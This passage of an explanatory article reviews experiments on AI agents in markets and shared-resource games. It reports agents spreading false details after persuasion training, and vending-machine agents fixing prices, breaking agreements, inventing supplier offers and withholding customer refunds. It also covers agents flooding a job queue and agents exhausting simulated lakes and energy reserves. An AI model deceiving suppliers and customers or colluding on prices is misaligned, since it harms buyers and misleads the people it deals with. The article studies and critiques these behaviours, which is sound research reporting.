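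They compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked the messages against the source material for false or harmful content. The table gives the results for the second version of the training. A win rate of 50 per cent means the audience liked the trained and original models' messages equally.

| Task | Model | Win rate of trained version | Type of false content | Before training | After training |
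|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts, and both rose for both models. Nine of the ten measures therefore got worse. In one example, the original model's output didn't include the material of a watch case, while the trained model's output described it as soft, flexible silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description. In another, a trained model changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

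The audience saw only the messages and could not check them against the facts, so a made-up detail could win votes without penalty. The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful, but the training did not reward accuracy.

The headline figures make the effect look larger than it was. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189 per cent, but from such a low starting point that more than 95 per cent of the posts still contained none. The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different versions of the training.

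Success and dishonesty didn't always increase together. Qwen's pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales, while Llama's posts won more often and contained less disinformation. Some of the change may come from the extra training itself rather than the audience's preferences. Training a model on randomly chosen messages would help separate the two effects.

El and Zou describe the danger as a race to the bottom, but their experiment did not include rivals that responded to each other's improvements. Each model learned from comparisons between its own messages. The experiment does show that a small amount of training on an audience's choices can increase deception. The gain in persuasiveness also extended beyond simulated people, since human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent.

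### Competing vending machines

In other tests, agents compete without further training. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, runs a simulation in which an LLM agent manages a vending machine for a year. An LLM agent is a large language model that acts repeatedly through tools. The agent starts with 500 dollars, orders stock, sets prices and answers emails from suppliers and customers. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* scores the agent by how much money it has at the end. In a second version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email and trade with each other.

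In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed in the Arena. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that they were told to make more money than the other models. Inc. Russia reported that the agents knew their rivals were AI systems but not which ones. They could complain to a simulated management, which accepted their complaints but never acted on them.

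GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody should sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle. Each bottle cost the agents $1.50. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so the next day it charged $2.14 as well. Sol then asked the management to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement.

A one-cent price cut can matter this much if buyers always choose the cheapest machine. If they want 30 bottles a day and three machines all charge $2.15, each machine sells ten bottles and makes a profit of $6.50. If one machine cuts its price to $2.14, it sells all 30 bottles and makes $19.20, but once the others match its price, each makes only $6.40.

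Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements in all six runs. It broke 11 agreements in total, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. It offered rivals wholesale discounts if they kept their retail prices where it wanted them, threatened price wars if they refused, and invented cheaper offers when bargaining with suppliers. It still finished behind Sol. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

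Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that these newer models did not collude in four Arena games from September. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games. All three models still deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up past prices and misled suppliers about agreed terms, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

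| Model | Average balance alone | Balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

Opus 5 earned the $11,182 when running a machine alone, not in the contest, as TechRepublic reports. Every model in the table made less money with rivals present. One would expect this if they had to share buyers or lower their prices, but the balances don't show how much of the loss went to customers as savings.

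Rivalry also can't explain all of the bad behaviour, because Opus 5 deliberately ignored customers who were owed refunds even when it had no competitors. A score that counts only money gives an agent a reason to avoid paying refunds, with or without competitors.

### Price-fixing without a private channel

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes pricing games with three to eight agents. All paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. In the standard economic version of this game, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut each other until the price is close to cost.

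When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see each other's prices on a public listings board, and they used it to match prices to the penny.

Sellers can sustain high prices without talking for the same reason fishers can sustain a shared stock. Suppose *n* sellers divide the profit equally, and any undercutting leads to a permanent price war with no profit for anyone. A seller that undercuts takes the whole profit once and nothing afterwards. Undercutting is not worthwhile if a seller values each round's profit at least 1 − 1/*n* times as much as the previous round's, which is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.88 for eight. Restraint preserves the stock in fishing, but among sellers it raises the price buyers pay, because no seller's reward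 includes the buyers' interests.

Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, since sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price if they competed fully. Anthropic does not report how far above cost prices stayed when the agents had only the listings board, or how many games it ran. The explicit agreements in the private channel are stronger evidence of collusion.

Anthropic suggests that agents collude easily because copies of the same model tend to make the same choices. But similarity does not always help them. In a repeated game where each agent could cooperate or betray the others, they all switched to betrayal at the same time and lost most of their reward. In another test, agents with conflicting instructions for the same piece of software sabotaged each other.

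Whether agents are told to maximise profit or to beat their rivals may also matter. A price agreement that raises everyone's profit equally helps an agent told to maximise profit, but it helps an agent told to finish first only if that agent breaks it. This would fit the stable prices in Anthropic's games and the broken promises in the July contest. However, the two tests also used different models and rules, so a proper comparison would have to change only the instruction.

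### Does competition serve customers?

Competition often benefits customers, as it did in some of these results. When Sol broke its price-fixing agreement, drinks became a cent cheaper, and a longer price war would have saved buyers more. Breaking such an agreement harms the seller who trusted it but helps everyone who buys a drink. The number of broken agreements is therefore a measure of how reliable an agent is as a partner, but a poor measure of the harm it does to the public.

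Whether competition between sellers helps buyers depends largely on what buyers can check. Buyers can compare prices, so price competition tends to help them as long as the sellers don't collude. But a seller can win customers by falsely claiming that a watch case is made of silicone, because buyers can't verify this from a sales pitch. More competition would reduce the harm from price-fixing, but it could make false claims more common, because an honest seller would lose more customers to a dishonest one.

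The instructions also limit what the tests show. An agent told only to make money has no explicit reason to treat suppliers fairly, and people bluff in board games without cheating in business. Inc. Russia reports that the models knew they were in a simulation, and that the researchers regarded the results as individual observations rather than a firm basis for ranking models by trustworthiness. Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, replied that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has yet shown that current AI models can.

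The instructions can't fully explain this behaviour, because models given a similar task behaved differently. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate price-fixing in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often than earlier versions, and used none of their deceptive tactics. It also made less money. A company choosing between these versions on profit alone would have rejected the more honest one, much as the courier company let its careful couriers go. But dishonesty doesn't reliably increase profit. Opus 5.5 deceived its suppliers and still earned less than Opus 5.

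## Do AI agents use up the resources they share?

The calculations for shared fisheries and energy reserves describe users who work out what is best for them. An AI agent may instead repeat whatever earned a reward in training, or follow an instruction without considering what will be left next month. Researchers have therefore given agents simulated apples, fish and electricity to share, and recorded how long the supply lasted.

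### Agents that learned by trial and error

The early experiments used reinforcement learning to train agents that began by acting at random. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents to collect apples on a small map. Each apple earned one point and grew back after a fixed delay. Agents could also fire a beam that removed a rival from the game for a while after two hits. Hitting a rival earned no points, so the only reason to do it was to pick apples without competition.

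After 40 million steps of training, agents fired the beam often if apples grew back slowly or if a hit removed the rival for a long time. They fired it less when apples were plentiful. Leibo and colleagues then matched aggressive and peaceful agents against each other. When individual and joint interests conflicted, the game was usually a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent collected more by being aggressive, whatever the other did, but two aggressive agents each collected less than two peaceful ones.

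These agents could not use up the apples, which grew back however many they took. They missed out on apples by shooting at each other and sitting out of the game. This helps explain why patience had the opposite effect to that in the fishery models. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards fired more, probably because removing a rival takes time now but brings extra apples later. When apples were very abundant, even patient agents left each other alone, since neither could pick them all.

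Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied a game in which agents picked apples that could run out. Apples grew back faster when there were more apples nearby, and a patch picked bare stayed bare until the game restarted. An agent playing alone learned to leave enough apples for regrowth, and its harvest came close to the best possible.

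Groups did much worse for part of their training. At first the agents wandered at random and apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 games they were so good at finding apples that they soon began to strip the map about halfway through each game. By learning to raise their own scores, the agents had lowered everyone's, and at the lowest point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.

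From about the 1,500th game the harvest recovered, and it eventually rose slightly above its starting level. The agents had learned to hit each other with a beam that removed the target for 25 steps, rather than to restrain their own picking. With fewer agents picking at any moment, the apples had time to regrow. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably.

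In another version, only one of twelve agents had the beam. That agent drove the others out of part of the map, harvested that part sustainably and collected more than they did. It had used force to become something like the single owner in Gordon's fishery. Harvests were more unequal on maps with areas that were easier to defend.

### Language models sharing a lake

Language models can read the rules of a game, so they can play without learning by trial and error. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five agents, all running the same model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately and at the same time. They then see what everyone caught and can discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses for good.

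The group can therefore catch 50 tons a month, or 10 tons each, indefinitely. Piatti and colleagues worded the instructions to encourage neither greed nor cooperation. They used the same arithmetic for two other settings, shepherds sharing a pasture and factories polluting a river. Each model played five times in each of the three settings, and a run counted as a success if the resource lasted 12 months.

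| Model | Successful runs | Average months survived | Average total per agent (best possible: 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Eight other models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20.0 to 24.0 |

Several of the models in the last row used up the resource in the first month of every run. Their agents each caught about 20 tons when they could have caught 120, so they did badly even when judged only on their own catch.

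Communication reduced overuse by 21 per cent, and 62 per cent of what the agents said to each other was negotiation. Talking had also helped people in the laboratory experiments with a shared investment. But the agents' agreements were fragile. Piatti and colleagues gave groups of four GPT-4o agents three months to settle on a catch, then added a newcomer with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of successful runs fell from 53 to 33 per cent, and the catches became much less equal. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch at first but cut back after the others talked to it.

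Piatti and colleagues also tried prompting each agent to consider what would happen if everyone acted as it did, a kind of moral reasoning that philosophers call universalization. The prompt each agent saw when choosing its catch, given in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025), included a warning that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount.

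The resource lasted significantly longer with this warning. Piatti and colleagues argue that most models failed because they could not work out the long-term effects of their choices on the group, and the result fits that explanation. But the warning gives the agent both a moral consideration and the sustainable limit, which it would otherwise have to calculate. An agent that cared only about its own future catch could use that limit too. Giving some agents the limit without any mention of "everyone" would help separate the two effects.

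### How later models do

All the models in the table are now old. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight later ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, in a harsher version of the lake. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round. An agent that catches less must use its savings, and it leaves the game permanently if they run out. In half the runs, the agents could write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and live under those that passed.

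Rehm used three lakes, one that stays at full size and two that shrink. The five agents need 35 units per round, but the middle lake shrinks until it can sustain a catch of only 32.5, and the smallest until it can sustain only 28. Savings from the early rounds can just cover the shortfall at the middle lake, but at the smallest, fishing alone cannot feed all five agents.

| Sustainable catch by the end | Nobody starved, without laws | Nobody starved, with laws | At least one agent survived, without laws | At least one agent survived, with laws |
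|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% | 72.5% | 85.0% |
| 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% | 20.0% | 25.0% |

The first figure, 52.5 per cent, isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 53.3, because Piatti and colleagues counted runs in which the resource lasted, whatever happened to individual agents. The nearest equivalent here is the 72.5 per cent of runs that reached the twelfth round with at least one survivor. But that figure is an average over eight models playing by different rules, so it doesn't show how much models have improved.

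Some starvation on the smallest lake was unavoidable without savings from elsewhere. But 28 units are exactly enough for four agents, so a lack of fish alone can't explain why no agent survived to the end in 80 per cent of the runs without laws. Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, although the improvement was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple tests. They made little difference on the shrinking lakes.

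### Four copies of a model and one energy reserve

The lake experiments show that agents often exhaust a resource, but they don't show what sensible self-interested users would have done in their place. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated this for the simulated energy reserve, which allows a comparison between agents and such users. In July 2026 they reported what happened when LLM agents ran the four households. Each run used four copies of one model, either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3.

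The instructions told each agent to maintain its own electricity supply throughout the run by meeting its essential needs, avoiding expensive grid power, switching off as little as possible and keeping its own battery usefully charged. They also explained that the reserve was shared and that heavy use would reduce its future capacity for everyone, including the agent. They did not ask the agent to protect the reserve or cooperate. The agents could not communicate or see what the others took, and they did not know that a run lasted 24 rounds.

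Each of the four households uses 10 kilowatt-hours a night, including 3 for appliances it can switch off. During the day it has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours, which it can store in its own battery or give to the reserve. If every household stores its whole surplus, each still needs 2.75 kilowatt-hours from the reserve, or 11 in total. The reserve can hold 60 kilowatt-hours and starts half full, the level at which it refills fastest.

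Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues changed only the refill rate between conditions. They describe each condition by its demand-to-yield ratio, which is the 11 kilowatt-hours the households need divided by the most the reserve can gain in a round. A ratio of 0.8 means abundance, and ratios of 1.1 and 1.2 mean scarcity. Their main measure, the reserve gap, is how far the reserve was below half full on average, counting rounds at or above half full as zero. The table shows the average of ten runs per model and condition, followed by the calculated results for self-interested users with different levels of patience (β).

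| Who used the reserve | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.0 | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 13.2% | 39.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0% | 0.5% | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| Grok-4.3 | 0% | 0% | 35.5% | 57.6% |
| Calculated users, β = 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 35.6% | 58.2% |
| Calculated users, β = 0.92 | 0% | 0% | 4.2% | 32.6% |
| Calculated users, β = 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three models kept the reserve healthy only while need did not exceed the fastest refill rate. With each model, every run at a ratio of 1.1 had a larger gap than every run at 1.0. The average reserve fell below half full between rounds 8 and 12 at a ratio of 1.1, and between rounds 5 and 7 at 1.2.

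Once the reserve is below half full, it also refills more slowly the emptier it gets. At a ratio of 1.2, it gains 9.2 kilowatt-hours a round when it holds 30, 8.1 when it holds 20 and 5.1 when it holds 10. Requests that slightly exceed the refill rate can therefore empty the reserve. GPT's agents asked for only 4 per cent more than the fastest refill rate during the first 12 rounds, but they emptied the reserve in all ten runs. Across the three models, the reserve was practically empty at some point in 29 of the 30 runs at this ratio.

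The households then had to buy power from the grid, and at least 93 per cent of these purchases came in the second half of the run. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call this overuse self-defeating, because the agents damaged the supply they were instructed to maintain.

### Short-sighted or selfish?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the LLM agents behaved like impatient users. The agents' gaps were closest to those of calculated users with a patience level between 0.90 and 0.92. Selfishness alone does not explain the agents' behaviour. Their instructions concerned only their own supply, but the calculated users are just as self-interested, and those with a patience level of 0.95 still protected the reserve.

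Separate interests still matter, because a joint owner with a patience level of only 0.90 would also have kept the reserve at least half full at all four ratios, unlike the impatient joint owner in the fish example. In these calculations, the reserve runs down only if its users are impatient and each considers only its own supply.

The comparison shows what happened to the reserve but can't show how the models reached their decisions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that poor planning, a partial understanding of how the reserve refills or a failure to coordinate could have produced the same pattern.

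Grok's results fit an even simpler explanation, in which each household stores all its surplus, switches nothing off and takes whatever it still lacks from the reserve. The table compares the results of this rule with Grok's. The figures for the rule are a new calculation from the published equations, not one by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues.

| | Simple rule | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average request in rounds 1–12, ratio 1.2 | 1.11 times the fastest refill | 1.11 times the fastest refill |
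| Reserve practically empty, ratio 1.2 | round 14 | round 14.3 on average |
| Reserve gap, ratio 1.1 | about 36% | 35.5% |
| Reserve gap, ratio 1.2 | about 58% | 57.6% |

A household following this rule gives no weight to the future. The rule still leaves the reserve at least half full at ratios of 0.8 and 1.0, so Grok's good results under abundance are not evidence of restraint. Grok's agents may have followed one rule at every refill rate, like the delivery robot that stayed plugged in however many chargers there were.

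The calculated users at 0.90 have almost the same gaps as the rule, so they were probably also taking nearly everything they lacked. Less patient users could hardly have taken more, so Grok's match with 0.90 doesn't show how impatient its agents were. Another test, with faster refills and higher demand but the same ratio of 1.2, suggests that the agents gave the future less weight than 0.90. In that test, the calculated users at 0.90 had a gap of 19 per cent, while the three models had gaps of 63 to 72 per cent.

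Grok's agents did eventually cut back. At a ratio of 1.2, the reserve was empty for the last ten rounds, and the four households were short about 110 kilowatt-hours in total over those rounds. They bought only 28 from the grid, so they must have covered the rest by switching things off, at about 2 kilowatt-hours per household per night. If each household had switched off about half a kilowatt-hour per night from the beginning, the reserve would have stayed about half full. Each would then have gone without 12 kilowatt-hours over the whole run, instead of going without about 20 and buying another 7.

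The other two models followed the rule less closely. GPT's agents asked for slightly less than the rule implies. Gemini's agents asked for much more, at 1.48 times the fastest refill rate, but their gap was smaller than Grok's, probably because they put some of their own surplus into the reserve. At a ratio of 1.2, more reasoning before each decision cut Gemini's gap from 45.5 to 10.2 per cent, but it made no clear difference to GPT's or Grok's.

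### How far the energy result applies

GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite are small versions of their model families, and all the main runs used low reasoning effort. Larger models might plan better, but this is uncertain because more reasoning had mixed results.

Using four copies of one model made the results easier to interpret, since the agents that emptied the reserve were the same kind that later suffered. But it also meant that any mistake was likely to occur in all four households at once. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not test a mixed group, in which one cautious model might slow the decline, or the others might use what it left.

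The agents also had no way to agree on limits. Communication reduced overuse in GovSim, and Ostrom's communities relied on rules and monitoring. The energy experiment therefore tested agents in conditions where people often overuse shared resources too. All the runs used the same instructions, and different wording might have changed the result.

The reserve refills slowly when it is low, which makes it more like a fish population than a battery. A small stock of fish grows slowly because fish need other fish to breed, whereas the sun can charge a nearly empty battery as easily as a half-full one. If the reserve refilled like a battery, overuse would still leave the households short of power, but it would not reduce the next day's supply in the same way. The experiment is therefore better evidence about agents sharing something that regrows than about electricity grids.

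### Larger groups

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied groups larger than four or five agents. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies in advance and turn them into code. Half the requests were for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group.

In one game, players share a resource such as a forest for 20 rounds. Each player can take an equal share of the whole stock or half that much. A full stock recovers completely if everyone takes the smaller amount, but nothing is left if everyone takes the larger one. With four players, one who switches to the larger amount removes an extra 1/8 of the stock. With 64, the same switch removes only an extra 1/128, so the player bears much less of the damage it does.

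Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher earnings. On a scale where 0 is the worst possible total earnings and 100 is the best, groups of four ended at 91 and groups of 64 ended at 15. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which total earnings fell as more agents shared a resource.

Large groups could do poorly even without selfish instructions. Groups of 64 made up entirely of Gemini's cooperative strategies reached only about 50, whereas Claude's and GPT's cooperative strategies did well at every size. Real users may not copy each other as the simulated ones did, and the strategies could not be rewritten during a game, so the results are more useful as a warning about group size than as a forecast.

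### Queues and crawlers

Agents can also overload a resource that recovers instantly, such as a computer's capacity to handle requests. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. Without another way to coordinate, they quickly set up background programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs accepted. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted, about one for every 20,500 requests.

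The agents gain no advantage from extra requests if they all make them, like the laboratories that spent most of a research fund applying for it. Anthropic does not report how many jobs the system could have accepted if the agents had taken turns, so we can't tell how much work the extra requests prevented.

Anthropic attributes both the flood and the price-fixing to the tendency of copies of a model to make the same choices. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of a software project. Similarity could make a sudden overload more likely, but very different agents might also flood the queue if asking more often gets jobs accepted sooner. Repeating the test with a mixture of models would show how much similarity matters. Anthropic suggests that a shared forum where agents agree on rules might help, depending on their instructions and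 how willing the model is to cooperate.

A similar overload has already happened outside the laboratory. Companies that train language models use crawlers, programs that automatically download large numbers of web pages. According to Willis and colleagues, crawlers competing for training data from small code-hosting sites sent so many requests that some sites went down. They cite a March 2025 notice from one of these sites, SourceHut. The effect was like a denial-of-service attack, in which someone deliberately overwhelms a site with traffic, but it was accidental.

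They do not say how much traffic each crawler caused or how long the sites were down. A crawler may also be a simple program with no language model choosing its next step, so this case is closer to Hardin's pasture than to the experiments with LLM agents. Each crawler's operator gets the pages it downloads, while the site's owner and other visitors suffer most of the harm. The households in the energy experiment would have benefited from being more patient because they needed the reserve later. A crawler's operator has less reason to hold back, since it can get data from many other sites if one small site fails.

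## Do abler agents or scarcer resources always make things worse?

In GovSim, the strongest models made the shared resource last longest, but in the energy experiment extra reasoning clearly helped only one of three models. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) argues that whether sophistication helps or harms a group depends on a single number, the resource's capacity divided by the number of agents.

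### Seven small models and one resource

Johnson made seven agents compete for a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time, such as a set of charging points or a hospital's wireless channel. In each round, every agent either requested access or held back. The system overloaded if requests exceeded its capacity. The agents knew neither the capacity nor how many other agents there were.

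Each agent contains a small language model with 124 to 410 million parameters. The model reads how many agents requested access in recent rounds and predicts the next number. An outside program then adds up the probabilities of all the numbers that fit within the capacity, which gives a forecast, *f*, of the chance that there will be room. The agent also has a disposition, *p*, between 0 and 1, and requests access with probability

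*p* × *f* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*)

An agent with *p* = 1 follows its model's forecast, and one with *p* = 0 does the opposite. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication.

| Level | What the agents are like |
|---|---|
| 1 | Independent coin flips, with no learning |
| 2 | Identical models whose dispositions change with their results |
| 3 | Different models that all follow their forecasts |
| 4 | Different models whose dispositions change with their results |
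| 5 | The same as level 4, but agents also join groups with similar dispositions |

Johnson calculated the results for levels 1 and 2 mathematically and simulated the other levels, with 20 runs of 500 rounds at each capacity. With few places, level 1 overloaded least and level 2 most. With four or more places, levels 4 and 5 did best, and with five or six they almost never overloaded. The curves for all five levels crossed where capacity was about half the number of agents. With 11 and 15 agents, the curves for levels 4 and 5 crossed at a similar point.

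Joining groups helped when places were scarce and did harm when they were plentiful. The seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own. This limits swings in demand, because a group of three adds at most three requests at once, rather than the seven added when all the agents move together. With 15 agents, groups reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points at a ratio of 0.40 and increased it by 8.9 points at 0.67. However, Johnson programmed the grouping rule into the agents, so the experiment doesn't show that they would form groups on their own.

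### A baseline that already knows the ratio

The simple agents at level 1 have a large advantage because each requests access with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. When seven agents share two places, each tries two-sevenths of the time, so they make two requests per round on average. Whoever sets this probability must know both numbers, so the result shows the value of knowing the ratio more than the value of simplicity. Johnson recommends that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations run identical cheap software in all the cars, but cheap software that wasn't set to this ratio could easily overload the chargers in every round.

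The baseline may also explain much of the crossover. Johnson spread the agents' starting dispositions evenly from 0 to 1. If all seven models made the same forecast, the formula would give an average request probability of one half, whatever the forecast was, so the agents would average 3.5 requests per round whether there was one place or six. Johnson reports that the level 5 agents averaged only three or four requests when places were plentiful.

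The table shows how often seven independent agents would overload the resource if they matched their probability to the capacity, as at level 1, or flipped a fair coin. The figures are a new calculation, not Johnson's.

| Places | Overload, matched probability | Overload, fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

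Agents that flip a fair coin are no more sophisticated than agents that flip a weighted one, but they do worse with up to three places and better with four or more, so the crossover is at a ratio of about 0.5. With one place, they overload slightly more often than Johnson's level 5 agents, which did so in 91.5 per cent of rounds. Johnson's crossover may therefore depend more on how often the agents tried than on learning or diversity. But independent coin flips can't explain the difference between levels 4 and 5, which comes from agents moving together.

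The overload rate also leaves out wasted capacity. With six places, the fair coins rarely overload because about two and a half places stay empty in an average round. The matched agents fill more places but overload in a third of rounds. Which is better depends on how much harm an overload does compared with an empty place.

### Winning by staying away

When there was only one place, the level 5 agents that tended to follow their forecasts won 84.2 per cent of rounds, even though the system overloaded in 91.5 per cent of them. Johnson compares this to the novel *Lord of the Flies* and writes that "tribal dominance is individually rational precisely when collective outcomes are worst", which sounds as if one group had seized the resource.

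The scoring rule suggests otherwise. An agent scores +1 if it requests access when there is room or holds back during an overload, and −1 otherwise. Requesting access wins only when there is room, so an agent could win at most 8.5 per cent of rounds that way. The followers must have won at least 75.7 per cent of rounds by holding back. This fits the formula, because when the models forecast a crowd, the followers stay away and the agents that oppose the forecasts request access. The followers were good at predicting crowds, but holding back still left them without the resource, as when a car avoids a busy charger and goes uncharged.

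Under the same rule, an overload can give the group its highest total score. With one place and one request, a perfect fit, one agent gains a point and six lose one, so the total is −5. With two requests the system overloads, but five agents gain a point and two lose one, so the total is +3. With two places, a perfect fit totals −3 and one request too many totals +1. The two totals are equal with three places, and the perfect fit scores better with four or more. When places are scarce, the score is therefore a bad proxy for avoiding overloads, and an agent that learns to raise its score isn't necessarily learning to protect the system.

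### Larger models in the same game

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested commercial models in a similar game with the same scoring rule. Groups of three or four agents shared one or two places. The larger models, including GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 53.8 per cent for smaller models. If each agent tried for a place with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents, they would overload the system in 26 per cent of rounds with three agents and one place, and 31 per cent with four agents and two places.

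Mori and Johnson told these agents both the capacity and the size of the group, so ignorance of the ratio can't explain their poor results. According to Mori and Johnson, similar agents reason in similar ways about the same recent history, so they tend to request access at the same time. Independent random choices avoid this clustering. But the evidence that larger models do worse is weak, because Mori and Johnson say they did not fully control for other differences between the runs.

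### Newer models under selfish instructions

In a February 2026 version of their study, Willis and colleagues compared newer models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5 Mini) with older ones (DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B). They again asked for selfish ("exploitative") and group-minded ("collective") strategies in code, and mixed the two kinds in different proportions in groups of 4 to 256 players.

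When players put their own gain first, the newer models tended to produce worse results for the group. In the shared forest, their groups earned close to the worst possible total unless most of the strategies were collective. Llama's and Mistral's groups did better without a collective majority. But when every strategy was collective, only Claude's groups earned the best possible total at every group size.

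Part of the difference may be that the newer models followed the instruction more closely. The researchers measured the gap between a model's average collective and average exploitative strategy, relative to the variation within each kind. In the forest game, this gap was 0.6 for Claude, 0.2 for Llama and 0.1 for Mistral. Mistral wrote similar strategies whatever the instruction, so asking it to be exploitative did little extra damage. Llama and Mistral also often failed to turn their ideas into working code, and leaving out the failures probably favoured simple strategies. Neither Llama nor Mistral is a reasoning model, and Willis and colleagues point to other research in which reasoning reduced cooperation. Six models are too few to separate these explanations.

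DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model, but it did best in another game, where each player either keeps one unit or puts it into a fund that is doubled and shared equally. In a group of four, a player who contributes a unit gets only half a unit back, although the group gains one overall. DeepSeek's groups did well even when every strategy was exploitative, whereas Claude's exploitative strategies contributed nothing and earned the lowest possible total. This game has no scarce resource, so selfish strategies can harm a group even without scarcity.

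In a third game, everyone benefits if at least half the players contribute. GPT's groups did extremely badly with 16 or more players. Some of its strategies relied on a rota, such as even-numbered players contributing in even-numbered rounds, although the instructions ruled this out. When other players didn't follow the rota, these strategies punished them by no longer contributing. Gemini's and Claude's groups had a milder problem. When most of their strategies were collective, more players contributed than the group needed.

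Strategies that harm the group can still help the individual user. In simulations of the fund game where users copied more successful users, Claude's exploitative strategies were the most common at the end of all 100 runs, for groups of both 4 and 64.

### When everyone makes the same good choice

A group can also waste a resource by using too little of it. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each to complete before a deadline, using two simulated servers. Server A broke down and then recovered. It could then process six jobs per round, but the status report still listed it as unavailable. Server B could process two jobs per round throughout.

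The agents first had to discover that A could recover. In one test, two models made 1,152 decisions without a description of how A might recover, and never tried A. When the researchers added a 69-word description and a more detailed status report, GPT-6 Luna chose A 58 per cent of the time and Claude Haiku 5.5 chose it 99 per cent of the time.

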